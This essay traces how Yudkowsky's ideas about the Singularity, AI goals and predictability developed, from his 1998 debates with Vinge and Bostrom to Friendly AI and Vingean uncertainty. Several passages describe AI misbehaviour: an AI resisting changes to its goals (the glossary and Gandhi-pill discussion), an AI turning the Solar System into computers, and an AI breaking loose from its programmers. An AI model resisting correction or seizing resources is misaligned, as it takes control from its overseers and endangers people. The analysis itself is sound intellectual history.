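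His recommendation stayed the same, and in the post he gave a further argument for it. He argued that every previous generation has died, and that in a billion years humanity will certainly have died out. Some generation will have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, so he asked, "Why push it off, even if we could?"

This is a much better reason for reaching the Singularity eventually than for reaching it soon. A century's wait is only one ten-millionth of a billion years. A later generation might also face better odds, because it might understand minds and values better than people did in 1998. Putting off the choice is pointless only if the odds would stay the same or get worse. To show that they would, Yudkowsky needed either his theory that goals can't be fixed or his forecast of a war.

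### Bostrom's park benches

Bostrom made two relevant arguments in his comment in the same collection, though he directed the first at Vinge's claim of unpredictability, not at Yudkowsky. He wrote that if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, people have no reason to try to make it happen in a desirable way, because they can't anticipate what their actions will lead to.

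Bostrom was talking about steering, but the same reasoning applies to speed. Someone who can't anticipate any consequences has no more reason to hurry than to wait. Vinge avoids this problem because, by 1998, he claimed only that progress would become less understandable, as his message in the selection by Finney and colleagues shows. Yudkowsky avoids it by making an exception. He claimed to know that whatever a superintelligence did would be for the best, even though he didn't know what it would do. A patient can trust a doctor in the same way without understanding the treatment, but the patient has evidence about doctors, and Yudkowsky had no comparable evidence about superintelligences.

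In his second argument, Bostrom attacks the exception. Humans will create the first superintelligences, or become them, so humans can influence what they value. Unless its creators make a serious mistake, a superintelligence will have their values, and it won't give up the most fundamental ones. Bostrom thought it was wrong to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to revolt and take up some worthier purpose. Such a tendency would be "at most a law of human psychology", and he wasn't sure it was even that. He thought a superintelligence could want only to turn all matter into as many park benches as possible, though he couldn't think of a reason for anyone to build such a superintelligence.

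He drew a forecast from this, which he called the track hypothesis. The most influential people might plausibly hold one of a small number of values when the first superintelligence appears. Each value defines an end state that contains as much of it as possible, and once events are on the track towards one of these states, they will reach it. Matter in the region that the superintelligence has colonised would gradually, though perhaps very quickly, take whatever shape best serves the value.

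Bostrom cautioned that even somebody who knew that the value was pleasure might be unable to work out which arrangement of the universe contains the most pleasure, or to imagine what such extreme bliss feels like. He thought that people could know what a superintelligence was aiming at but not how the result would look or feel, whereas Yudkowsky thought they could know the result would be good without knowing the aim.

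Yudkowsky began *Singularity Analysis* as a response to Hanson's collection, so he knew Bostrom's comment, but he still thought goals programmed by humans were very unlikely to last.

### The best case for haste

Yudkowsky's theory of morality is the weakest part of his position, but much of the rest does not depend on it. His practical case for speed is the race with nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he proposed 2010 as the target date for the AI and preferred 2005. He admitted that progress might be slower, and claimed only that nobody could count on delaying until 2020. He also counted a war with billions of deaths as at least a partial failure, because he thought most supporters wanted to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, which is a more ordinary motive than any in the interim-goal argument.

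Uncertainty about values strengthens this case. If humanity dies out, nobody on Earth will discover what was worth doing, whereas a surviving mind can keep looking. Uncertainty is also a good reason not to fix present human values in a machine permanently. People in most past centuries would have installed views on slavery or the position of women that almost nobody would now want to live under, and present views may contain equally bad errors. A superintelligence that is still trying to find out what is good could correct those errors, but one that only obeys its makers might preserve them.

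He also made a safety argument in the technical note that ends his comment for Hanson. A programmer who imposes a goal has to express it in symbols, and the meaning of those symbols can change. The goal "serve humans" gives no protection if "humans" comes to mean robots or "serve" comes to mean exterminate. An AI with imposed goals will also keep acting if it starts to think irrationally. An AI that holds its goals only because it has reasons for them would lose the goals when the reasons failed, and become inert. He thought this elegant and concluded that people should never lie to an AI or try to control it "except with truthful logic".

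This is a serious attempt to design a machine that fails safely, but it covers only errors that leave the AI with no goal. An AI might conclude through faulty reasoning that something worthless is the ultimate good. It would then have a reason for its goal, though a bad one, and would pursue it just like the AI with an imposed goal. The AI could also be dangerous earlier, while it is still looking for the answer. Its interim goal is to become more intelligent, which takes computing power and therefore matter. It could use up the Earth before finding out whether the people living there were valuable.

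The race with nanotechnology is therefore a reason to move quickly, and its strength depends on the risk of war in each year of waiting. It doesn't justify indifference to what kind of mind gets built. To justify that indifference, Yudkowsky needed his claim that a rational mind ends up with the right goals whatever its makers do. Bostrom's park bench example is a better argument against this claim than it looks, because it requires only that a mind can be very good at reaching a goal that isn't worth reaching. Yudkowsky gave reasons to think that such a goal would be fragile, but none of them shows that a mind couldn't protect it.

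However, Bostrom was too optimistic about the makers. He treated unintended values as the result of a serious mistake, as if competent people would normally avoid it, but Yudkowsky's example of "serve humans" shows how easily it could happen. If goals are as hard to express as Yudkowsky thought and as durable as Bostrom thought, a hurried project would probably produce a superintelligence that had the wrong goal and kept it. In that case, the years Yudkowsky wanted to save by hurrying are the ones in which people could still influence the outcome.

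In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he judges himself similarly. He writes that he was good at refuting other people's positions and would have found the gap in his own if he had looked as hard. Because he had proved that the meaningless case wasn't worth considering, he hadn't thought it necessary to define "meaning" or "intelligence" rigorously. He had thought he could plan around the gap in his understanding, and called the plan a best guess. His later rule is that nobody should build a superintelligence on an interim understanding, even the best one available.

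## How the first Singularity Institute texts kept and limited the horizon

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Six months earlier, in *The Plan to Singularity*, he had still wanted an AI that would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. In June 2001 the institute published his nearly book-length guide to building an AI that would benefit people however intelligent it became. Designing such an AI requires predicting something about a mind smarter than the designer, so in the institute's early texts Yudkowsky had to limit Vinge's claim that people cannot foresee what follows the Singularity. He still held that people could not foresee a superintelligence's thoughts and inventions, but he now thought they could foresee much about its goals.

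### From an AI industry to a private team

The *Plan* had called for a nonprofit institute but had given it a supporting role. Yudkowsky thought then that a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. The institute would pay for a prototype, open-source volunteers would develop the core program, and companies would build an industry on it, starting with an intelligent debugger for programmers. He expected the institute to begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor.

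Yudkowsky later added a note saying that much of the document had become obsolete since the institute was created. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute didn't plan to develop its AI as open source. A plan for a private research team to design a seed AI in three stages replaced the whole technological timeline. The advice on how to start an institute was obsolete because the institute now existed. He credited the new strategy largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which he now thought might need fewer resources, and he kept the old plan as a fallback.

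If thousands of volunteers and rival companies build an AI, nobody is in a good position to choose its goals, but a single team would be. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) takes as its default scenario one seed AI that becomes superintelligent and has, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". On that assumption, the team's decisions about goals could matter more than anything else people do. But the note in the *Plan* doesn't mention goals, so it isn't evidence that founding the institute changed his mind about them. The surviving texts show only that he changed his mind between January 2000 and April 2001, when he revised *The Singularitarian Principles* to take account of Friendly AI.

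The two versions of Yudkowsky's technical work, "Coding a Transhuman AI", also differ in tone. *Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) announced the half-finished first version with joke titles including "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps" and "Applied Theology 101". *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000) announced the revision on 18 May 2000, two months before the Singularity Institute was founded, as a guide to building a self-improving or "seed" AI. In it, Yudkowsky declared that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". He hoped to take a printed copy to a meeting of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, on Foresight's website, described the work as a discussion of general intelligence and of programs that understand and rewrite their own source code.

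Neither notice from 2000 mentions Vinge, Powers or the Singularity. Yudkowsky may just have been writing for a more technical audience, since he was still using Vinge's vocabulary elsewhere.

### What the early texts meant by "Singularity"

| Text | Meaning of "Singularity" | Vinge |
|---|---|---|
| *The Plan to Singularity*, January 2000 | "The technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence" | Appears in the phrase "Vingean headbands" |
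| Letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, March 2000 | The arrival of minds smarter than people, which causes people's predictions to fail | Credited with the term and quoted |
| *The Singularitarian Principles*, revised April 2001 | "The technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence" | Quoted from page 47 |
| *Creating Friendly AI*, June 2001 | A transition with an "other side", which the opening chapters don't define further | Not named in the section on the Singularity |

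The institute also had an introductory page called "What Is the Singularity?", which LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* lists among Yudkowsky's writings. The page defined the Singularity much as the *Plan* did and credited Vinge with the term.

In all these definitions, the Singularity begins with a mind smarter than a human, as Vinge had insisted. Only the letter makes the failure of prediction part of the definition. Yudkowsky wrote it to correct the magazine's columnist, Michael Swaine, who had described the Singularity as a rushing pace of change. He reposted it in July 2001 in *Re: What is the singularity?*, with the institute's name in his signature. Yudkowsky explained that the word had come full circle. It began as a mathematical term for a function that goes to infinity, then described the centre of a black hole, then a breakdown in people's ability to understand the future, and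 finally any futuristic graph that goes to infinity.

One such graph showed world population reaching infinity in 2029, which had nothing to do with smarter minds. He included himself among those who had "half-seriously" speculated that progress would become infinite, and repeated the series of shrinking doubling times from "Staring into the Singularity". He also wrote that the opening pages of *A Fire Upon the Deep* show that enhanced minds are better at enhancing intelligence. He thus used the novel to illustrate the runaway, but didn't call it his source for the idea.

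The letter simplifies the history a little. It says that Vinge was the first to use the term about the future, which leaves out Ulam's recollection of von Neumann, which Vinge himself had cited in 1993. It also explains Vinge's passage using a black hole comparison that comes from his *Omni* column and isn't in the sentences the letter quotes.

In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky called Vinge's version of the Singularity the "Event Horizon". He supported it by asking whether a dog could have understood an ape, whether a hunter-gatherer could have predicted Socrates, and whether Socrates could have predicted the 1800s. If none of them could, he saw little reason to think that people's current ideas about the future were right. He distinguished this view from others, including one in which enormously faster economic growth ends poverty and one in which every human becomes a Power with a private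 network of universes.

He then claimed that people who hold these different views should divide their efforts in about the same way. This makes sense if the only useful choice is how fast to reach the Singularity, but not once people can also choose an AI's goals. Someone who thinks those goals will last has a lot of design work to do, while someone who thinks nothing beyond the Singularity is foreseeable has no reason to do it.

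The revised *Principles* contain both Yudkowsky's old position and his new one. He wrote that he had once been sure a superintelligence would be super-ethical. He still thought this "probably true", but wrote that the invention of Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated". The text also discusses a "Shiva-Singularity", in which every superintelligence exterminates humanity. He thought even this might be a goal all humans could share, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age.

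### What a designer has to know in advance

*Creating Friendly AI* defines a Friendly AI as one that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit humans and don't harm them, however far it later advances. Yudkowsky ruled out methods that depend on keeping the AI stupid or making it believe falsehoods, because they would fail in the long run. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force, so safety had to come from its goals.

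He introduced goals with the example of a thermostat that turns on the heating at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74. Anyone who knows this can predict that the room will stay at about 73, without knowing when the heating will come on or which of the enormous number of possible arrangements of air molecules will occur. The prediction holds only if the equipment is powerful enough, since in extreme heat the room may still get hotter than 75.

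A second example applies the same reasoning to an AI. On an imaginary planet, one party, the Dexters, wants everyone to drive on the right, and another, the Sinisters, wants everyone to drive on the left. Both parties want fewer accidents but disagree about which side is safer. Yudkowsky argued that a perfectly Friendly traffic controller would use whichever side minimises accidents. Its designers can know this before anyone knows which side is safer, but to predict which side it will pick, they would have to answer that question themselves.

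The designers can therefore predict which goals the AI's actions will serve without predicting the actions themselves. This was the main difference from Yudkowsky's position in 1998, when he thought a superintelligence's outward behaviour might follow simple rules but he had no idea what it would want.

He therefore thought that lists of prohibitions were a poor way to make an AI safe. He divided the problem into *content* (getting a particular decision right), *acquisition* (being able to learn what is right) and *structure* (wanting to learn it). Programmers would almost certainly make mistakes about content. An AI that was able and wanted to learn what is right could correct those mistakes, but one that merely followed its instructions would carry them into every later stage of its growth.

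Yudkowsky handled uncertainty about the runaway as an engineer would. A cautious forecaster of a toll bridge's revenue assumes that few people will use it, but a cautious engineer assumes that many will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Likewise, a cautious forecaster expects an AI to improve slowly with human help, while a cautious designer plans for superintelligence within weeks or hours, with no outside help and no chance to recover from an error. He noted that a 0.1 percent chance of this outcome would matter as much as the certainty of an AI that controls traffic. A thousandth of six billion lives is six million, and a traffic system might be responsible for a few million.

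With this approach, a designer doesn't need to know whether the change will take hours or decades, as long as the design works in both cases, just as a minivan can use a bridge built for tanks. But Yudkowsky conceded that a designer could make the assumptions so severe that the problem has no solution. If the first program to take off was stupid enough, he wasn't sure that any programming or training would leave lasting structures in it.

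The predictions about an AI's aims depend on its goals lasting, and Yudkowsky had largely reversed his earlier view on whether they would. In 1998 he expected intelligence to wear away any goals that humans imposed. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* describes an AI that regards its highest goals as correct by definition. It warns that such an AI would have a motive to resist anyone who tried to change those goals, so imposed goals could be dangerous because they were too durable.

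In a later overview of his work, Yudkowsky explained this with an example about Gandhi. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and knows that he would then kill them. Similarly, a mind that can modify itself precisely should tend to keep its existing motives. Yudkowsky concluded that the goals of the first mind able to improve itself might determine the future of intelligence from Earth. This is close to Bostrom's 1998 argument about superintelligences and their fundamental values.

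The Gandhi argument shows that a mind has a motive to keep its goals, but not that it can. A program might change them by accident, or might never have had a consistent set of goals. Yudkowsky offered it as a rough argument and described a formal theory of precise self-modification as a research programme, so he didn't consider the matter proved. The argument also offers no reassurance if the goal was badly chosen. The glossary describes a "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", in which an AI asked to solve a famous mathematical problem turns the whole Solar System into computers and kills everyone. The AI's aim is perfectly predictable, and people die because it pursues that aim. Yudkowsky recalled hearing the first version of the story from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky.

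### What stayed beyond the horizon

A Friendly AI's inventions remained unforeseeable. In Yudkowsky's plan, the first Friendly AI was meant to act as a "Transition Guide". It would develop nanotechnology and any later technologies safely, use its own judgement to see what came next, and bring humanity through to "whatever life is like on the other side of the Singularity". He expected to know whose interests the guide would serve, but didn't specify what that life would be like.

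Yudkowsky described one possible destination in some detail, though in 1996 he had called such discussion futile. In the "Sysop Scenario", a superintelligence runs all the matter in human space, as an operating system runs a computer. It makes killing, harming or altering people without their permission as impossible as breaking a law of physics, and otherwise leaves them free. This forecast was conditional on an assumption about the AI's aims, that individual choice might be the most important part of Friendliness. He called the discussion of the scenario technically a side issue.

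Yudkowsky recommended Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, or at least *Permutation City*, for a concrete picture of such a life. He wrote that a passage in *Diaspora* had affected his "entire train of thought about the Singularity", although he thought most of the book was wrong. In that passage, nobody may help a citizen who has gone mad and cannot consent. Yudkowsky annotated it with questions, such as why the citizen hadn't authorised help in advance. Vinge's fiction had supplied words for beings too great to understand, but Egan's was more useful to a designer who had to decide how such a being should treat people.

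Yudkowsky also kept the horizon when he described the AI's aims. In the *Principles*, he wrote that he would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years, and that he expected there was at least as much left to learn. In particular, he believed there was some argument he hadn't yet found that was as deep as any he knew. So he wanted a Friendly AI to equal or exceed human philosophical ability instead of following one particular brand of altruism. In *Creating Friendly AI* he imagined that a later researcher might write a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, based on an utterly different philosophy. A "truly perfect" Friendly AI could redesign itself along those lines, and would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

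The AI would treat its highest goals as probably right but possibly mistaken. Yudkowsky told readers of his earlier work that he no longer proposed objective morality as the foundation. He had replaced it with "renormalization", roughly a mind using its own standards to correct those same standards. The designers would then rely on how the AI changed its mind, without knowing everything it would eventually conclude.

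An AI that cannot revise its aims will preserve its makers' errors, but the more freely it can revise them, the harder it is to predict what they will become. Yudkowsky defined a "philosophical crisis" as the AI discovering something that breaks it loose from everything its programmers taught it, and described this as "just like a catastrophic failure of Friendliness, except that the AI is right". People would need to follow the AI's reasoning to tell a crisis from a failure, and they might not be intelligent enough. The designers' predictions of the AI's aims are therefore least reliable when it decides that the aims they gave it were wrong.

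Seven months later, in *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked whether minds that live forever would get bored. He proposed that they could keep taking on new problems as they became smarter, with emotions tied to each stage of the work. Solving a Rubik's Cube for the first time is fun, but a smarter mind that recognises every version as the same puzzle needs something harder. He guessed that the supply of comprehensible problems grows much faster than intelligence, though he didn't have the mathematics to prove it.

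Yudkowsky warned that "the standard caution about the transhuman Event Horizon still holds", and that no aspect of the Singularity was "knowably understandable". But he needed only one solution that humans could understand to show that boredom isn't inevitable. That solution would still be valid even if superintelligences lived in some quite different and better way.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky tells authors that they still can't write stories about daily life after the Singularity, but he gives a new reason. Vinge thought that a writer couldn't invent the thoughts of a smarter mind. Yudkowsky argues here that human emotions evolved in a hostile universe, so a story about people who are never in danger would make less emotional sense to a present-day reader, even if the writer got everything right.

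### A stronger chess player

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of the split between actions and aims uses chess and came several years after *Creating Friendly AI*. "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007) explains the unpredictability claim with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it does by making the same moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them reliably. In October 2008, the blog posts "Expected Creative Surprises" and "Belief in Intelligence" added to this that a weaker player can still predict that the stronger one will win.

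Greater skill in a chess opponent makes the winner easier to predict but the moves harder to follow. As a rough illustration, suppose the weaker player can narrow each of the opponent's forty moves to three equally likely options. The chance of naming all forty correctly is one in 3^40, or about one in twelve quintillion. But if the opponent is rated 800 points higher, the standard chess rating formula gives the opponent an expected score of about 99 percent, counting a draw as half a win.

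Deep Blue's programmers relied on this. None of them could have beaten Garry Kasparov, so they could not have supplied the winning moves. They built a machine to search for those moves, and had good reason to trust that it would search better than they could.

But chess is an unusually favourable case. The rules define winning exactly, neither player can change them, and thousands of earlier games show how strong each player is. An AI designer has to define a good future, may define it wrongly, and has no record of earlier superintelligences. A designer who doesn't know the AI's aim can predict only that the AI will achieve it.

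### How later accounts describe the debt

In "Three Major Singularity Schools", Yudkowsky also tried to say which ideas belonged to whom. He associated the school he called Accelerating Change with Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who extrapolates exponential trends in technology; the Event Horizon with Vinge; and the Intelligence Explosion with I. J. Good and himself. He argued that the core claims of all three schools support one another but that their strong versions conflict. For instance, if smarter minds make the future absolutely unpredictable, nobody can extend today's trends to 2099.

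The division is useful and resembles the one Bostrom made in 1998, but it doesn't describe Vinge very well. He had quoted Good's intelligence explosion in 1993 and made the runaway part of his own argument, so he belongs in the third school too. The strong claim that Yudkowsky assigned to him also goes further than Vinge's 1998 restatement, in which he said only that progress would become less understandable. In *Singularity debate*, Yudkowsky (1998) had joked that each man saw the Singularity "as if he himself had invented it", and the 2007 classification similarly gives each thinker his own Singularity.

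It also simplifies Yudkowsky's past. In his later overview, he writes that the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the steady doubling in computing power. That was true of his work by then, but later versions of "Staring into the Singularity" open with those doublings. He also writes that "Singularity" had a much narrower meaning when the institute began. The institute's own definition was narrow, but in a letter of March 2000 he was already complaining that people often used the word for accelerating progress.

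Yudkowsky declares there that his work up to 2002 is obsolete, which includes all the institute's first texts and *Singularity Fun Theory*. This is a reasonable warning not to treat them as his current opinions, but it overstates how much of their content is obsolete. For example, the idea in *Creating Friendly AI* that designers should predict what an AI is trying to do, rather than its individual choices, remained central to his later work.

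*FAI FAQ draft*, from about 2011, mistakenly attributed the phrase "event horizon" and a comparison to black holes to Vinge's 1993 essay. A reader objected that the essay mentions neither. The reader noted that Wikipedia made a similar claim but cited the institute's page "What Is the Singularity?", which gave no source. A 2013 copy of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* still credits Vinge with an analogy to what lies beyond the event horizon of a black hole.

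By March 2026 Wikipedia's article correctly gave the *Omni* column as the source and quoted Vinge's phrase, which refers to the centre of a black hole, not its horizon. The image was also circulating before the institute existed. Stewart Brand's *The Clock of the Long Now*, a 1999 book about long-term thinking, explains the event horizon and the singularity inside it, and says Vinge applied the metaphor to human events.

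Another reader of the draft pointed out that physics works at an event horizon and breaks down only at or near the singularity. An event horizon hides what is inside a black hole, but an outside observer can still measure the black hole's mass, electric charge and spin. The horizon metaphor therefore suits Yudkowsky's later position, that people can know a few important things about a mind whose thoughts are hidden from them. It suits Vinge's position less well, and in the 1998 debate he had kept "singularity" when others on the list preferred "horizon".

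The institute's later definitions gave less space to unpredictability. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who both worked there, used both "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" to mean a fairly rapid chain of events leading from human-level AI to systems that far surpass humanity. They listed Vinge among earlier writers on the subject, along with Alan Turing, Good, Minsky, Solomonoff and Yudkowsky. In their opening definition, they did not address whether people could understand the result.

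Yudkowsky eventually stopped using the word "Singularity". When Horgan asked him in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* how his vision differed from Kurzweil's, he answered that it had become a "suitcase word" with too many incompatible meanings. He also said that it was "just plain weird" to extend a graph of technological progress past the point where it predicts smarter-than-human AI, because such an AI "breaks your graphs". He still held the idea from page 47 that extrapolation fails when smarter minds appear. But he no longer thought that a superintelligence would be good by default, and told Horgan that a good outcome would take hard work.

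Yudkowsky kept Vinge's name for the part of the idea he still used. Around 2015, on Arbital, a website for explanations that he helped to start, he defined "Vingean uncertainty" as the state of someone reasoning about a sufficiently intelligent agent. As the agent gets smarter, that person becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, researchers at the renamed institute, used "Vingean reflection" for a related problem in AI design, in which a program that builds a smarter successor has to decide whether to trust it without being able to predict everything it will do.

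The name credits Vinge with a little more than the early documents support. In his 1987 commentary, he described losing confidence about a smarter mind but not gaining confidence about results. He came closer in 1998 when he suggested measurable goals, but he didn't turn the suggestion into a way of predicting what a superintelligence would do. Yudkowsky did, and used it to make a much darker forecast, summarized in the title of his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
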